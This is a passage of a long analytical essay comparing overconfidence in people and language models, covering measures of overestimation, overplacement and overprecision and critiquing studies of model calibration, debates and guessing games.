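| Further runs of the same model | 7 | (8 − 6) − (7 − 7) = 2 |

The model's answers and estimates are the same in every row, but it places itself correctly against people and overplaces itself by three questions against other models. A researcher can avoid this discrepancy by telling the model whose score to estimate.

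If the model is compared with people, it may really be much better or much worse than they are. A model that scored 9 when people averaged 5 would be like the strong player on an ordinary quiz. If it made cautious estimates, it would appear to underplace itself, even if those estimates were sensible. The people in the study don't have this problem as a group, because they are compared with one another and their real differences average out to zero.

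When the others are further runs of the same model, the real difference also averages zero. Skill is the same in every run and only luck varies, so vL is small. Moore and Healy's model therefore predicts almost no misplacement on hard or easy questions. A clear gap between a language model's estimates for itself and for its other runs would be hard to explain as reasonable inference.

How much a model overplaces itself relative to other models can depend on which models it is compared with. If it gave the same estimate of its relative performance in both cases, it would overplace itself more against this year's best systems than against those of 2024.

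### Models in the role of experts and laypeople

To study placement, Xu and colleagues told their three models (Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) to answer the science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Separately, they asked each model how many of ten questions such a person could answer correctly. The estimates were high for experts and low for laymen, but the models answered about equally well in every role. Llama 3 and GPT-4o also gave low estimates for the randomly chosen person, while Claude's were closer to the score it achieved in that role.

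Xu and colleagues calculate overplacement by subtracting in the opposite order from Moore and Healy, so the results are easy to misread. When they report that all three models showed "overplacement" towards experts, they mean that the models rated experts too highly compared with themselves, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement.

A more serious problem is that the "others" were the same model playing a role. Suppose a model scores 6 out of 10 and estimates 6 for itself and 3 for a layman. It still scores 6 when playing the layman, so Moore and Healy's formula gives (6 − 3) − (6 − 6) = 3, a large overplacement. If real laypeople would have scored 3, the correct figure is (6 − 3) − (6 − 3) = 0. On expert-level questions with four options each, guessing would score roughly 3 out of 10, so a low estimate for laypeople may well have been accurate.

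The experiment is therefore not a strict measure of overplacement. But it shows that a model's estimate for someone else can change a great deal depending on how that person is described, so the exact wording of Moore's question about "others" matters.

### Debates that both sides expected to win

In a contest with one winner and one loser, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this fact to study ten models in 60 debates on public policy. Each debate had three rounds, and after each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet between 0 and 100.

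The average bet should have been 50, but it was 72.9 after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3 by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with bets of 75 or more.

Prasad and Nguyen call this last result logically impossible, which is a little too strong. As with the drivers, two sides with different information can each have good reason to expect to win a particular debate. But they can't both be right, so accurate bets would still average 50 over many debates. By the end, the two models had also seen nearly all the same speeches, so their information differed little.

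The researchers then had models debate identical copies of themselves, which removes any real difference in ability:

| Debate | Average bet after opening | Average bet at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Stating the odds outright corrected the opening bets, but the bets still rose during the debate. In another version, the researchers falsely told the models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater. The average opening bet was 63.9, almost the same as against an equal. In Xu and colleagues' results, by contrast, the description of the other person changed the estimate considerably.

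Average opening bets differed between models. Against a copy described as equally capable, DeepSeek's small reasoning model bet 77, Claude 3.7 Sonnet bet 56 and Gemini 2.0 Flash bet 43. Gemini's average suggests underplacement, if anything.

Of the research on models here, these debates come closest to a strict test of overplacement. The models compared themselves with a real opponent, and their confidence should average 50 across the whole group. That average doesn't give the correct answer for any single debate. Prasad and Nguyen had AI judges pick the winners, but the judges disagreed with one another and sometimes reversed their own verdicts. The debates also produced no scores to put into Moore and Healy's formula. Finally, the researchers told models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, and a bet of $75 need not mean a 75% chance of winning.

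People also overestimate their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' answers varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for the models' opening bets. The students' and models' averages come from different debates, so comparing them doesn't show which group overplaces itself more.

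### A guessing game against people

Economists use a game that, like *Family Feud*, rewards players for predicting other people. Everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as half. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 25. If the others all work that out and guess 25, the best guess is about 12. Each further step of this reasoning lowers the best guess, until it reaches zero. A low guess suggests that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

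In *Strategizing with AI* (*Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, 2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play 16 versions of the game that researchers had previously run with people. Each model played each version 50 times. The models usually guessed lower than people had, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE's press release, which the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics reposted as *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study* (2026), added that models often end up "playing 'too smart' and losing".

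The figures support this only for some models. A player aiming at half the average expects the average to be twice their guess. The table gives these expected averages for the two versions based on an experiment with undergraduates that Nagel published in 1995. The students' actual average was 27.1 when the target was half the average and 36.7 when it was two-thirds.

| Model | Guess, target one half | Average it implies | Guess, target two-thirds | Average it implies |
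|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 40.8 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 39.2 | 22.2 | 33.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Llama and Gemini overestimated the students' reasoning in both versions. Claude was nearly right in the first version and overestimated it in the second. The two GPT models underestimated it in the first version, where they predicted higher guesses than the students made.

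The models would not necessarily have lost either, since guessing lower than people do is often the right way to beat them. In the first version, the winning number would have been about 13.5, and every model's average guess was closer to it than the students' average guess. In the second version, the winning number would have been about 24.5, and every model's average guess except Llama's was closer to it than the students'.

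Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills and education. This makes the guesses harder to interpret, because a model could have been imitating a student as well as predicting what students would do.

The game doesn't measure overplacement, because nobody estimated a score or a chance of winning. To measure it, a researcher could ask the model after each guess for its chance of beating a randomly selected student, and then compare the guess with the numbers the students chose.

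## Overprecision, or being too sure

A player can be right about her score on average and still be too sure of it. Moore and Healy define overprecision on a quiz as a belief about the score that covers too narrow a range. In their example, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 out of 10. If those beliefs were well calibrated, at most about ten students would have scored 5 or higher. If 20 scored above 5, the students were too sure.

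Those 20 students also underestimated their scores, so a person can be overprecise without thinking too highly of herself. She can also be overprecise without comparing herself with anyone else.

The three errors are related in practice. In the experiment with 18 quizzes, students whose estimates of the other person's score covered a narrow range tended to misplace themselves less, on both easy and hard quizzes. They presumably had better information, which made them both surer and more accurate. Because a narrow range can be justified, any measure of overprecision has to compare certainty with accuracy.

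### Intervals that miss the truth

Researchers have traditionally measured overprecision by asking people for a range. For example, they might ask for a low and a high estimate of the Nile's length, chosen so that the person is 90% sure the true length lies in between. If people's confidence were accurate, about nine in ten of these ranges would contain the right answer. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, fewer than half did.

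Asking for intervals may exaggerate overprecision. An interval from one mile to a million miles certainly contains the length of the Nile, but it is useless as an answer. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that asking for an interval gives people a reason to be precise that other questions don't. If so, people could give intervals that are too narrow even when they know how uncertain they are. A chatbot trained to be helpful could do the same.

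*Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020) mentions two other common criticisms of these intervals: people find them hard to understand, and they don't naturally think about confidence this way. In the paper's own experiments, people were heavily overprecise about weights on one measure and underprecise on another. In one experiment, 446 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs and stated the chance that each guess was within ten pounds of the truth. They gave an average of 66% but were right 36% of the time. In another, 115 people guessed weights and the numbers on bingo balls, and for each guess gave a range that should have contained the truth half the time. The ranges contained it 69% of the time for weights and 66% for bingo balls.

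The bingo result is the odder of the two. The balls were numbered from 1 to 100, so a 50% range should have included 50 numbers. The hit rate suggests that participants included about 66.

Moore and Schatz also asked people how surprised they were by the right answers. People who are very sure should be more surprised to learn that they are wrong, and those who rated their confidence highly were more surprised. People who gave narrow ranges were not noticeably more surprised than people who gave wide ones, so the ranges may have been a poor guide to how sure people felt.

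Most research would not reveal such disagreements because, as Moore and Hale (2021) point out in *Comparing Measures of Overprecision*, researchers rarely use more than one of the measures in a study. Li (2024) compared several and found that they correlate less than they "should".

*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes a way to measure people's confidence without asking them to report it. A caterer who would lose more by running out of food than by having leftovers should order more meals than she expects to need. The less sure she is of the number of guests, the more extra meals she should order, so the size of her adjustment shows how sure she is. People in the research adjusted their estimates less than they should have given what they knew, which is overprecision. Researchers could give a model the same kind of choice.

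### Rewarding an honest belief distribution

A belief distribution contains much more information than an interval, and researchers can pay for it in a way that rewards honesty. Moore and Healy's rule does this with a payment of 1 + 2*p* dollars minus the sum of the squared probabilities, where *p* is the probability given to the score that occurred.

To see why this works, let *b* be the probability that a student really gives to a score, and *r* the probability she reports. The payment she should expect on average is:

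1 + 2 × sum of (*b* × *r*) − sum of *r*²

This is equal to:

1 + sum of *b*² − sum of (*b* − *r*)²

She can change only the last term, because the rest depends only on what she believes. The squared differences add up to zero when every reported probability matches her belief. Any other report makes the sum positive, which lowers her expected payment.

The table shows this for a student who gives 20% to a score of 6, 60% to 7 and 20% to 8.

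| What she reports | Payment she should expect |
|---|---|
| Her real belief | $1.44 |
| 10% on 6, 80% on 7, 10% on 8 | $1.38 |
| 100% on 7 | $1.20 |
| 20% on each score from 5 to 9 | $1.20 |

Pretending to be certain costs her 24 cents, and so does pretending to be much less sure than she is. But a mild exaggeration costs only 6 cents, so she has little incentive to avoid small misreports. The argument also depends on her wanting as much money as possible on average and not minding the risk.

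The rule gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, even when those beliefs are wrong. If people with this student's belief actually score anywhere from 5 to 9 with equal probability, they will earn an average of $0.96 by reporting honestly, not the $1.44 they expect. They could earn $1.20 if they knew how uncertain their scores really were, so overprecision costs them money.

A researcher can describe the same rule to a model, but a model has no use for the money. The rule would influence a model more if developers used it as a reward during training.

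### How sure Moore and Healy's students were

To measure overprecision, Moore and Healy took the range of scores in each belief distribution whose total probability was closest to 90%. On average, these ranges covered 3.11 of the 11 possible scores and had a total probability of 90.5%. The actual score fell inside the range 73.1% of the time. In a fifth of all estimates, students said they were 100% sure of the exact score.

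The size of the error depended on when the students made their estimates:

| Time of estimate | Score inside the range |
|---|---|
| Before the quiz | 55.1% |
| After the quiz, before seeing the answers | 85.6% |
| After marking their own quiz (other person's score only) | 84.4% |

Moore's October respondents made their estimates after the task, so the middle row is the closest comparison. If the students still gave their ranges a probability of about 90% at that stage, they were too sure by only about 5 points, compared with about 35 before the quiz. *Family Feud* players probably know less about how they did than people who have just taken a trivia quiz, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could be larger for them.

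Unlike overestimation and overplacement, overprecision did not reverse between easy and hard quizzes. Confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty, in every round, and for both the student's own score and the other person's. Moore and Healy got similar results with ranges of 50% to 80%, and when they compared the spread of the beliefs with the spread of the actual scores. The students had some sense of their own uncertainty, since those who gave wider ranges for their own scores after a quiz also tended to be further from the truth, with a correlation of 0.54.

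Moore and Healy's model explains errors in estimation and placement as reasonable responses to poor information. They acknowledge that it explains little about when people will be overprecise.

### Mean absolute deviation and the April survey

For his April survey, Moore chose to measure mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance of a distribution's values from its centre. A smaller MAD means greater certainty. According to the abstract, a respondent is overprecise if the reported distribution has a smaller MAD than the true one.

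We can return to the student with the 20%, 60% and 20% belief and assume that the true scores of people who hold this belief are spread evenly from 5 to 9.

| Score | Reported probability | True share | Distance from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 2 |
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 7 | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 9 | 0% | 20% | 2 |

- Reported MAD: (0.2 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.4
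- True MAD: (0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = 1.2

She expects to be off by 0.4 of a question on average, but people with her belief are off by 1.2, so her overprecision is 0.8.

Identifying overprecision requires comparing people's certainty with the truth. *Overconfidence is universal?* measured the spread of people's belief distributions in four populations and found that men were generally more certain than women, though not everywhere. The paper adds that the researchers could not tell whether the certainty was warranted.

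A MAD describes only how wide a distribution is, so it can give a different result from a hit rate. If the student had given 20% to each score from 1 to 5, while the true scores still ran from 5 to 9, both distributions would have a MAD of 1.2, and she would not count as overprecise by that measure. But she would look extremely overprecise by hit rate, because she would have been certain that her score was no higher than 5, which is true of only 20% of people with that belief.

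The MAD usefully separates two errors, because it treats her mistake purely as underestimating her score by 4. But it doesn't show that she was too sure of that low estimate. To include this, a researcher could measure how far the true scores are from her own best guess of 3. The average distance is 4, much more than the 1.2 that her distribution implies.

### What the true distribution is

A person who has taken one quiz has only one true score. A single number has a MAD of zero, so if it were the true distribution, nobody could be overprecise. The true distribution therefore has to come from many scores, and the result depends on which scores the researcher uses.

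The correct comparison for a belief about one's own score is with the scores of people who hold the same belief, as in the example above. The scores of everyone in the study would be a poor choice. They might have a MAD of 2, while a player who remembers her answers well reports a MAD of 0.4 and is off by 0.4 on average. She would appear to be overprecise by 1.6 even though her certainty was exactly right. Few people report identical distributions, so in practice a researcher would have to group similar ones, or compare the average error people expect with the average error they make.

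The problem disappears if the question is about another participant chosen at random, as it was in part of Moore and Healy's experiment. The best answer is the actual distribution of everyone's scores, which the researcher can observe. Moore doesn't say in the April abstract what outcomes his respondents had to consider or how he would calculate the true distribution.

Having a model take the same quiz a hundred times doesn't solve the problem. A model that gives the same ten answers every time gets the same score every time, so its true distribution would have a MAD of zero. Any uncertainty it stated about its score would count as underprecision, even though it has no access to what the 100 people in the survey said. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, would vary its answers and scores, and the same stated belief could then count as overprecise.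 A better test would be to give the model many different quizzes and measure how much its scores vary when it states similar beliefs.

Combining the runs can also hide overprecision. If a model is certain that it scored 6 in one run and certain that it scored 8 in another, each distribution has a MAD of 0, but the average of the two distributions has a MAD of 1. A researcher who combined the runs before calculating the MAD would conclude that the model had been fairly unsure.

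These choices matter for the October study only if Moore used the same measure again, and he doesn't say in the abstract how he measured overprecision.

### Whether belief distributions make people less sure

Asking people for a belief distribution might change how sure they are. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed doing this to reduce overprecision. They showed people the full range of possible answers, divided into bins, and asked for the probability that the correct answer was in each. They calculated a 90% interval from each distribution, starting with the most likely bin and adding its neighbours, and compared these intervals with 90% intervals that people had stated directly.

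| What people estimated | Stated intervals containing the truth | Calculated intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The calculated intervals did much better each time, although only those in the first row came close to 90%. They were wider, covering 36 years on average for the presidents, compared with 18 for the stated intervals, but their midpoints were no closer to the truth.

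People who had given eight belief distributions for presidents then stated wider intervals for the other presidents, averaging 20.8 years instead of 15.6. Haran and colleagues took this as evidence that the exercise had made people consider a wider range of answers.

Hu and Simmons (2022) raised another possibility in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* People who see a row of bins may feel they ought to put something in most of them, including ones they consider impossible. Their distributions would then be wider than their beliefs.

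To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured confidence the same way for everyone. Participants made a prediction, and some also gave a belief distribution. Everyone then stated how likely their prediction was to be right, which usually meant within a few points of the actual result. Participants predicted sports results in five of the ten studies and other respondents' preferences in the other five, such as the percentage who would choose Thanksgiving over Christmas. Predicting preferences is close to the *Family Feud* task.

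Hu and Simmons expected to confirm that belief distributions reduce overconfidence, but they usually found the opposite. In the study that included the Thanksgiving question, people who gave a distribution rated their chance of being within five percentage points of the truth about 4 points higher than people who only made a prediction. The difference was about 5 points in two studies of basketball scores. Some studies found no significant effect, but none found a significant decrease. Participants were overconfident in every version of every study, so any increase in confidence made their overconfidence worse.

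The results of the two papers are compatible. Hu and Simmons also found, in most of the studies where they could check, that intervals calculated from distributions were wider than stated ones. A person can put most of the probability close to her prediction, which reassures her that she was right, and spread the rest over bins she doesn't believe in, which widens the calculated interval. In two of the studies, some participants first marked the outcomes they thought possible and then gave a distribution. More than 60% of them put some probability on outcomes they had not marked.

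The increase in confidence seems to come from assigning probabilities. In the basketball studies, people who only marked the possible outcomes were about as confident as those who just made a prediction. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the effect of belief distributions on later intervals.

Scattered probability would also distort a MAD. If the student with the 20%, 60% and 20% belief put 1% on each of the other eight scores and reduced the rest in proportion, her reported MAD would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7 measured from the median, or 0.8 measured from the mean, making her look much less overprecise than she was. People who move sliders on a screen may do this more often than models that write out a list of numbers. If so, the format alone could create a difference between Moore's two groups.

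### Intervals and distributions from models

Models also give intervals that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 500 estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to estimate each answer's power of ten (10 to the power of 13 for the pennies) and give an interval around it. On average, their 99% intervals contained the right answer only about 65% of the time.

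Asking for more certainty made little difference. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. For the third column, the researchers built a set of likely answers from the model's next-token probabilities instead of asking it for an interval.

| Certainty requested | Stated intervals containing the truth | Sets from token probabilities containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
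| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a "perception tunnel", meaning that each time it answers, it considers only some of the possibilities it could have inferred from the evidence and treats them as the only ones. If those possibilities held 65% of the probability, a 90% interval would contain the truth about 59% of the time (0.90 × 65%), and a 99% interval about 64% of the time. GPT-4o mini's results were close to this. But a model that gave much the same interval whatever level of certainty the researchers requested would also contain the truth about equally often at both levels, so these figures don't establish the theory.

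Newer models do better. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested models that looked up information and then gave 90% intervals for numerical forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the truth 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. No model reached 90%, but newer versions generally came closer than older ones from the same company. These rates are higher than most of the human rates above, but the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

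How researchers treat missing answers can affect such results. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for 95% intervals and marked a response as invalid if it lacked the three required numbers. Most of the invalid responses were requests for clarification or more information, which the researchers consider appropriate when a model has little confidence. A study that drops such responses measures certainty only on the questions the model answered.

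There is less evidence about full belief distributions. Models often give confidence figures for competing answers that add up to far more than 100%, whereas the figures in a distribution must add up to exactly 100%. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Wang and colleagues had models state such a distribution over possible answers. Calibration improved on several sets of questions, especially for smaller models, but worsened for one small model on olympiad mathematics.

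The same summary covers a study by Meister and colleagues of how well models predict the distribution of people's opinions. Distributions that the models stated in words were closer to the real ones than those taken from token probabilities. GPT-4o mini's intervals showed the opposite pattern, but the opinion study is more relevant to a task about what other people said.

A stated distribution might not reflect whatever guides a model's other responses. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief from many of its responses and compared it with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses and the facts. For weak models, it was a significantly worse summary of the inferred belief.

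*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a stricter test. If a model's choices depend on its stated beliefs, its choices should contain no information about what is true beyond what those beliefs contain. For example, a model might always say that it has a 50% chance of having scored 7 or more, but accept bets on this mostly when it has. Its bets would then contain information that the stated probability left out, so a researcher could not treat that probability as the belief behind its choices.

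People's answers have a similar weakness. In one of their football studies, Hu and Simmons offered participants a bet on their own predictions. The width of participants' intervals had almost no relation to whether they took the bet, with correlations of −0.05 for stated intervals and −0.11 for intervals calculated from distributions. Their answers to direct questions about confidence had a stronger correlation, at 0.28.

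### Moore's theory of why thinking systems are overprecise

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, argues that people are too sure because they neglect the ways they could be wrong, which can be so numerous that it is hard to consider them all. A *Family Feud* player might allow for bad luck on a close question but never consider that the people surveyed were much older than she is. The range she estimates for her score will then be too narrow.

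As an argument about thinking systems in general, people and models included, this needs three premises:

1. The system makes mistakes.
2. It overlooks some of the ways in which it could be mistaken.
3. It makes no sufficient allowance for what it has overlooked.

People and models make mistakes, and there is good evidence that people overlook possibilities. Haran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people became less confident after considering evidence against their answers. Hu and Simmons's participants became more confident after seeing every possible outcome, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because a list of outcomes isn't a list of reasons why one might be wrong. In two exploratory studies, Hu and Simmons asked people why their confidence had changed. Many of those whose confidence fell said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered, while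 most of those whose confidence rose said that their prediction now seemed more likely or the alternatives implausible.

Moore and Healy's students took easy, medium and hard quizzes in a mixed order and learned their score after each one, so they soon had reason to expect their scores to vary widely. Yet they neglected this possibility, and before each quiz they gave ranges for their score that were far too narrow.

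The evidence from models for Moore's theory is mixed. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities covered many right answers that its stated intervals missed, so the model had computed much of the uncertainty that it failed to state. That part of the error doesn't come from overlooked possibilities. But even the token probabilities covered the right answer only 90% of the time when the target was 99%, and overlooked possibilities could explain the remaining gap. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration from AI agents by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, which also fits Moore's theory.

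The third premise is the weakest, because a system can allow for mistakes without knowing what they are. It needs only a record of how often it has been wrong. Epstein and colleagues corrected their models' intervals this way. They measured how far the truth had fallen outside the intervals on earlier questions, then widened every new interval by the amount that would have captured the truth on 99% of those questions. The corrected intervals came very close to the 99% target. The method doesn't require knowing why the original intervals were wrong, and it works as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

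A system can therefore overcome overprecision with the right feedback, and some respondents even err in the other direction, as people did with the bingo balls. Overprecision also doesn't always show bad reasoning. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that we shouldn't expect even rational people to be perfectly calibrated on a given test. Researchers should first work out how far a rational person's confidence would differ from her accuracy on those questions, and then compare real people with that prediction. A set of *Family Feud* questions with surprising answers, for instance, could make a careful player look overprecise.

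## Whether one group can be called more overconfident

As of early December 2026, Moore's October study appears to have no published results and no public preregistration. Forecasting closed on 30 November. The Social Science Prediction Platform invites forecasters to log in to compare their predictions with the results "upon release", but gives no date. A preregistration may still exist, because researchers can keep one private until they publish.

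When results come, they will presumably include an average for each group on each measure. Getting from those averages to the conclusion that people, or models, are more overconfident takes four premises:

1. The questions were equally hard for both groups.
2. A stated number means the same thing from a person and from a model.
3. The people and the models in the study are comparable samples.
4. The three measures agree.

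There is a serious objection to each of them.

### An invented result

In this example, which uses invented figures, both groups answer ten questions worth one point each. Each participant estimates their own score and the average score of the people in the study.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Estimate of own score | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Estimate of people's score | 5.5 | 5.8 |
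| Reported MAD | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| True MAD | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The three measures follow from these figures:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 5.5 − 5.0 = +0.5 | 7.6 − 8.0 = −0.4 |
| Overplacement | (5.5 − 5.5) − (5.0 − 5.0) = 0 | (7.6 − 5.8) − (8.0 − 5.0) = −1.2 |
| Overprecision | 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5 | 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 |

The models show less overestimation and overplacement than people but more overprecision, so which group is more overconfident depends on the measure.

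It is also hard to say how large the difference in overprecision is, because it depends on the calculation. People and the models are nearly tied if it is calculated by subtraction, but the difference is large if it is calculated by division, since people's beliefs were two-thirds as wide as they should have been and the models' only one-third as wide. The definition Moore gave in April fits either calculation.

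Nor does a lower figure always mean better judgement. On overplacement, the models' −1.2 is a bigger mistake than people's zero.

### How unequal scores could produce the result

The hard–easy effect could account for the models' lower overestimation. In Moore and Healy's model, reasonable estimates lie, on average, between the expected score and the actual one. Suppose both groups expected to score 6⅔ and gave that expectation a weight of 0.3:

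- People: (0.3 × 6⅔) + (0.7 × 5.0) = 5.5
- Models: (0.3 × 6⅔) + (0.7 × 8.0) = 7.6

These are the estimates in the invented result. The two groups could therefore judge themselves in the same way and still fall on opposite sides of zero, because one scored below 6⅔ and the other above it.

A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the groups follow the same rule. But a study with one level of difficulty can't rule out a shared rule. A researcher could test for one by giving the models questions hard enough that they also average 5.0, and seeing what they estimate.

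| Models' estimate when they score 5.0 | Overestimation | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | −0.2 | Lower |
| 5.5 | +0.5 | The same |
| 7.0 | +2.0 | Much higher |

The case in the last row is a real possibility, because in LifeEval the models' confidence rose much less than their accuracy as the questions got easier. A model like that can look modest on an easy test and badly overconfident on a hard one.

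It would be cheaper to keep the original questions and adjust for scores afterwards. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of confidence about blackjack strategy, uses this approach. Its 118 participants were 80.1% confident on average and right 62.0% of the time. The researchers wanted to know what goes along with confidence that knowledge doesn't justify, so they correlated confidence with other variables while controlling for the percentage correct. For Moore's data, a similar calculation would fit this equation:

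estimate = a + b × score + c × group

Here "group" is 0 for a person and 1 for a model, and *c* is the average difference between the estimates of a model and a person with the same score.

This adjustment can itself create a difference between the groups. Say people know they usually score about 5, while models' estimates lean towards 8. A person on a lucky day and a model on an unlucky run both score 6.5. With the same weight of 0.3, the person's estimate averages (0.3 × 5) + (0.7 × 6.5) = 6.05, and the model's averages (0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 6.5) = 6.95. The model looks 0.9 points more overconfident, although both estimates combine the evidence equally well. Testing both groups at several levels of difficulty, and comparing them where their average scores are equal, avoids most of this problem.

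Unequal scores affect the other two measures as well. The models were 3.0 points ahead of people but estimated a lead of 1.8, because they underestimated their own scores by 0.4 and overestimated people's by 0.8. People were compared with their own group, so on average they had no lead to underestimate. Scores close to the maximum also have less room to vary, and a reported MAD cannot be below zero, so overprecision could not have exceeded 0.9 for the models or 1.5 for people.

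### Whether a stated number means the same thing

People usually round when they state a confidence such as "80%", and many models do too. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from chat models on LifeEval were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. All of GPT-4o's figures were multiples of five, but only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were. Rounding matters more for a belief distribution than for a single answer. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of four unlikely scores, and rounds to the nearest five, will report zero for all four, which makes the distribution look narrower than their actual belief.

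Researchers also have to decide how to treat confidence figures that break the rules of probability. When a model's confidence in the options of a multiple-choice question did not add up to 100%, Michael and colleagues divided each figure by the total. This is sensible, but it can hide large differences in stated confidence. For example, a model that gives 90% to a score of 7 and 90% to a score of 8 ends up with the same distribution as one that gives 50% to each.

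A model's token probabilities are an alternative to its stated confidence, but people have none to compare them with. Michael and colleagues examined these probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence and were, if anything, slightly less well calibrated. They are also hard to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. Once it has written "the answer should be C", it is very likely to write C again, whether or not C is right.

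The wording of the request affects some models far more than others. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presenting an answer to a maths word problem as the model's own raised stated confidence by about 30 points for the small Llama 3.1 but by less than one point for the larger Qwen3. A researcher therefore can't correct for wording by subtracting the same amount from every model's stated confidence.

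People are not consistent either. Li, Hale and Moore, in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, describe an experiment in which about 240 people looked at blurred images and had to say, for example, whether they had seen a chimpanzee or a baseball player. The participants estimated their scores and then expressed their certainty about the estimate in four ways:

- They rated their confidence of being within one point, from 1 to 7.
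- They chose how much of a $1 bonus to bet on being within one point.
- They gave a range that they were 90% sure contained their score.
- They gave a probability for every possible score.

If people had a settled degree of certainty and reported it four times, the four answers should agree fairly well. The researchers simulated such people, added as much random noise as the real answers contained, and got an average correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.11 in the real answers. Academics at a conference on the forecasting platform had also predicted much closer agreement. Moore and his colleagues suspect that people have only a vague sense of certainty and work out an answer each time someone asks.

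This weakens the second premise more than any peculiarity of models does. If the same person's certainty depends so much on the question, a gap between people and models on one question may disappear on another. Asking both groups in several ways would show whether the gap persists.

Asking people how many answers they got right, instead of how confident they are in each one, can also change the result. *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?* (Murad, Sefton and Starmer, 2016) cites three studies in which people were overconfident about individual answers, but most were well calibrated or underconfident about their total. Many of the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested overestimated their totals. Measuring confidence in totals, as Moore's study seems to, might therefore make people look better relative to chatbots than measuring confidence in each answer would.

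### Payment for accuracy

Psychologists have often asked people how confident they are without paying them for accuracy, while economists usually pay them. Murad and colleagues compared the two methods on one quiz, in which participants picked the more populous of two cities. One group filled in the sentence "I am ___% confident that my answer is correct". The other group chose, in each of 20 rows, between a fixed sum of money and a bet that paid £10 if their answer was right.

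The point at which someone switches from the fixed sum to the bet indicates her confidence. If she thinks she has a 67% chance of being right, the bet is worth £6.70 to her on average, so she should prefer it to any smaller sum. But if she dislikes risk, she might accept £5.50 instead of betting, and the researcher would record her confidence as about 55%.

People who stated their confidence showed the usual hard–easy effect, while those who bet appeared underconfident overall. Correcting for each person's attitude to risk made this underconfidence much smaller but did not remove it. The payment method had therefore created some of the underconfidence, and a researcher who compared paid people with unpaid models could mistake the people's risk aversion for good judgement.

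Evidence from other studies on the effect of payment is mixed. According to Murad and colleagues, people in one experiment were most overconfident when they were not paid for their confidence reports, while in another, payment made little or no difference to people's forecasts of how they would do relative to others.

Payment can also backfire when people misunderstand it. In one experiment in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017), people could improve their chances of a $50 prize by giving accurate ranges for the percentage of black dots in a picture. Many gave absurdly wide ranges. Prims and Moore think they did this because they believed any range containing the answer would score, however wide it was.

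Money gives a model no incentive, and describing the payment rule to it would change the wording of the request. One solution is to compare the models with both a paid and an unpaid group of people and check whether the result is the same.

### A thousand runs are not a thousand individuals

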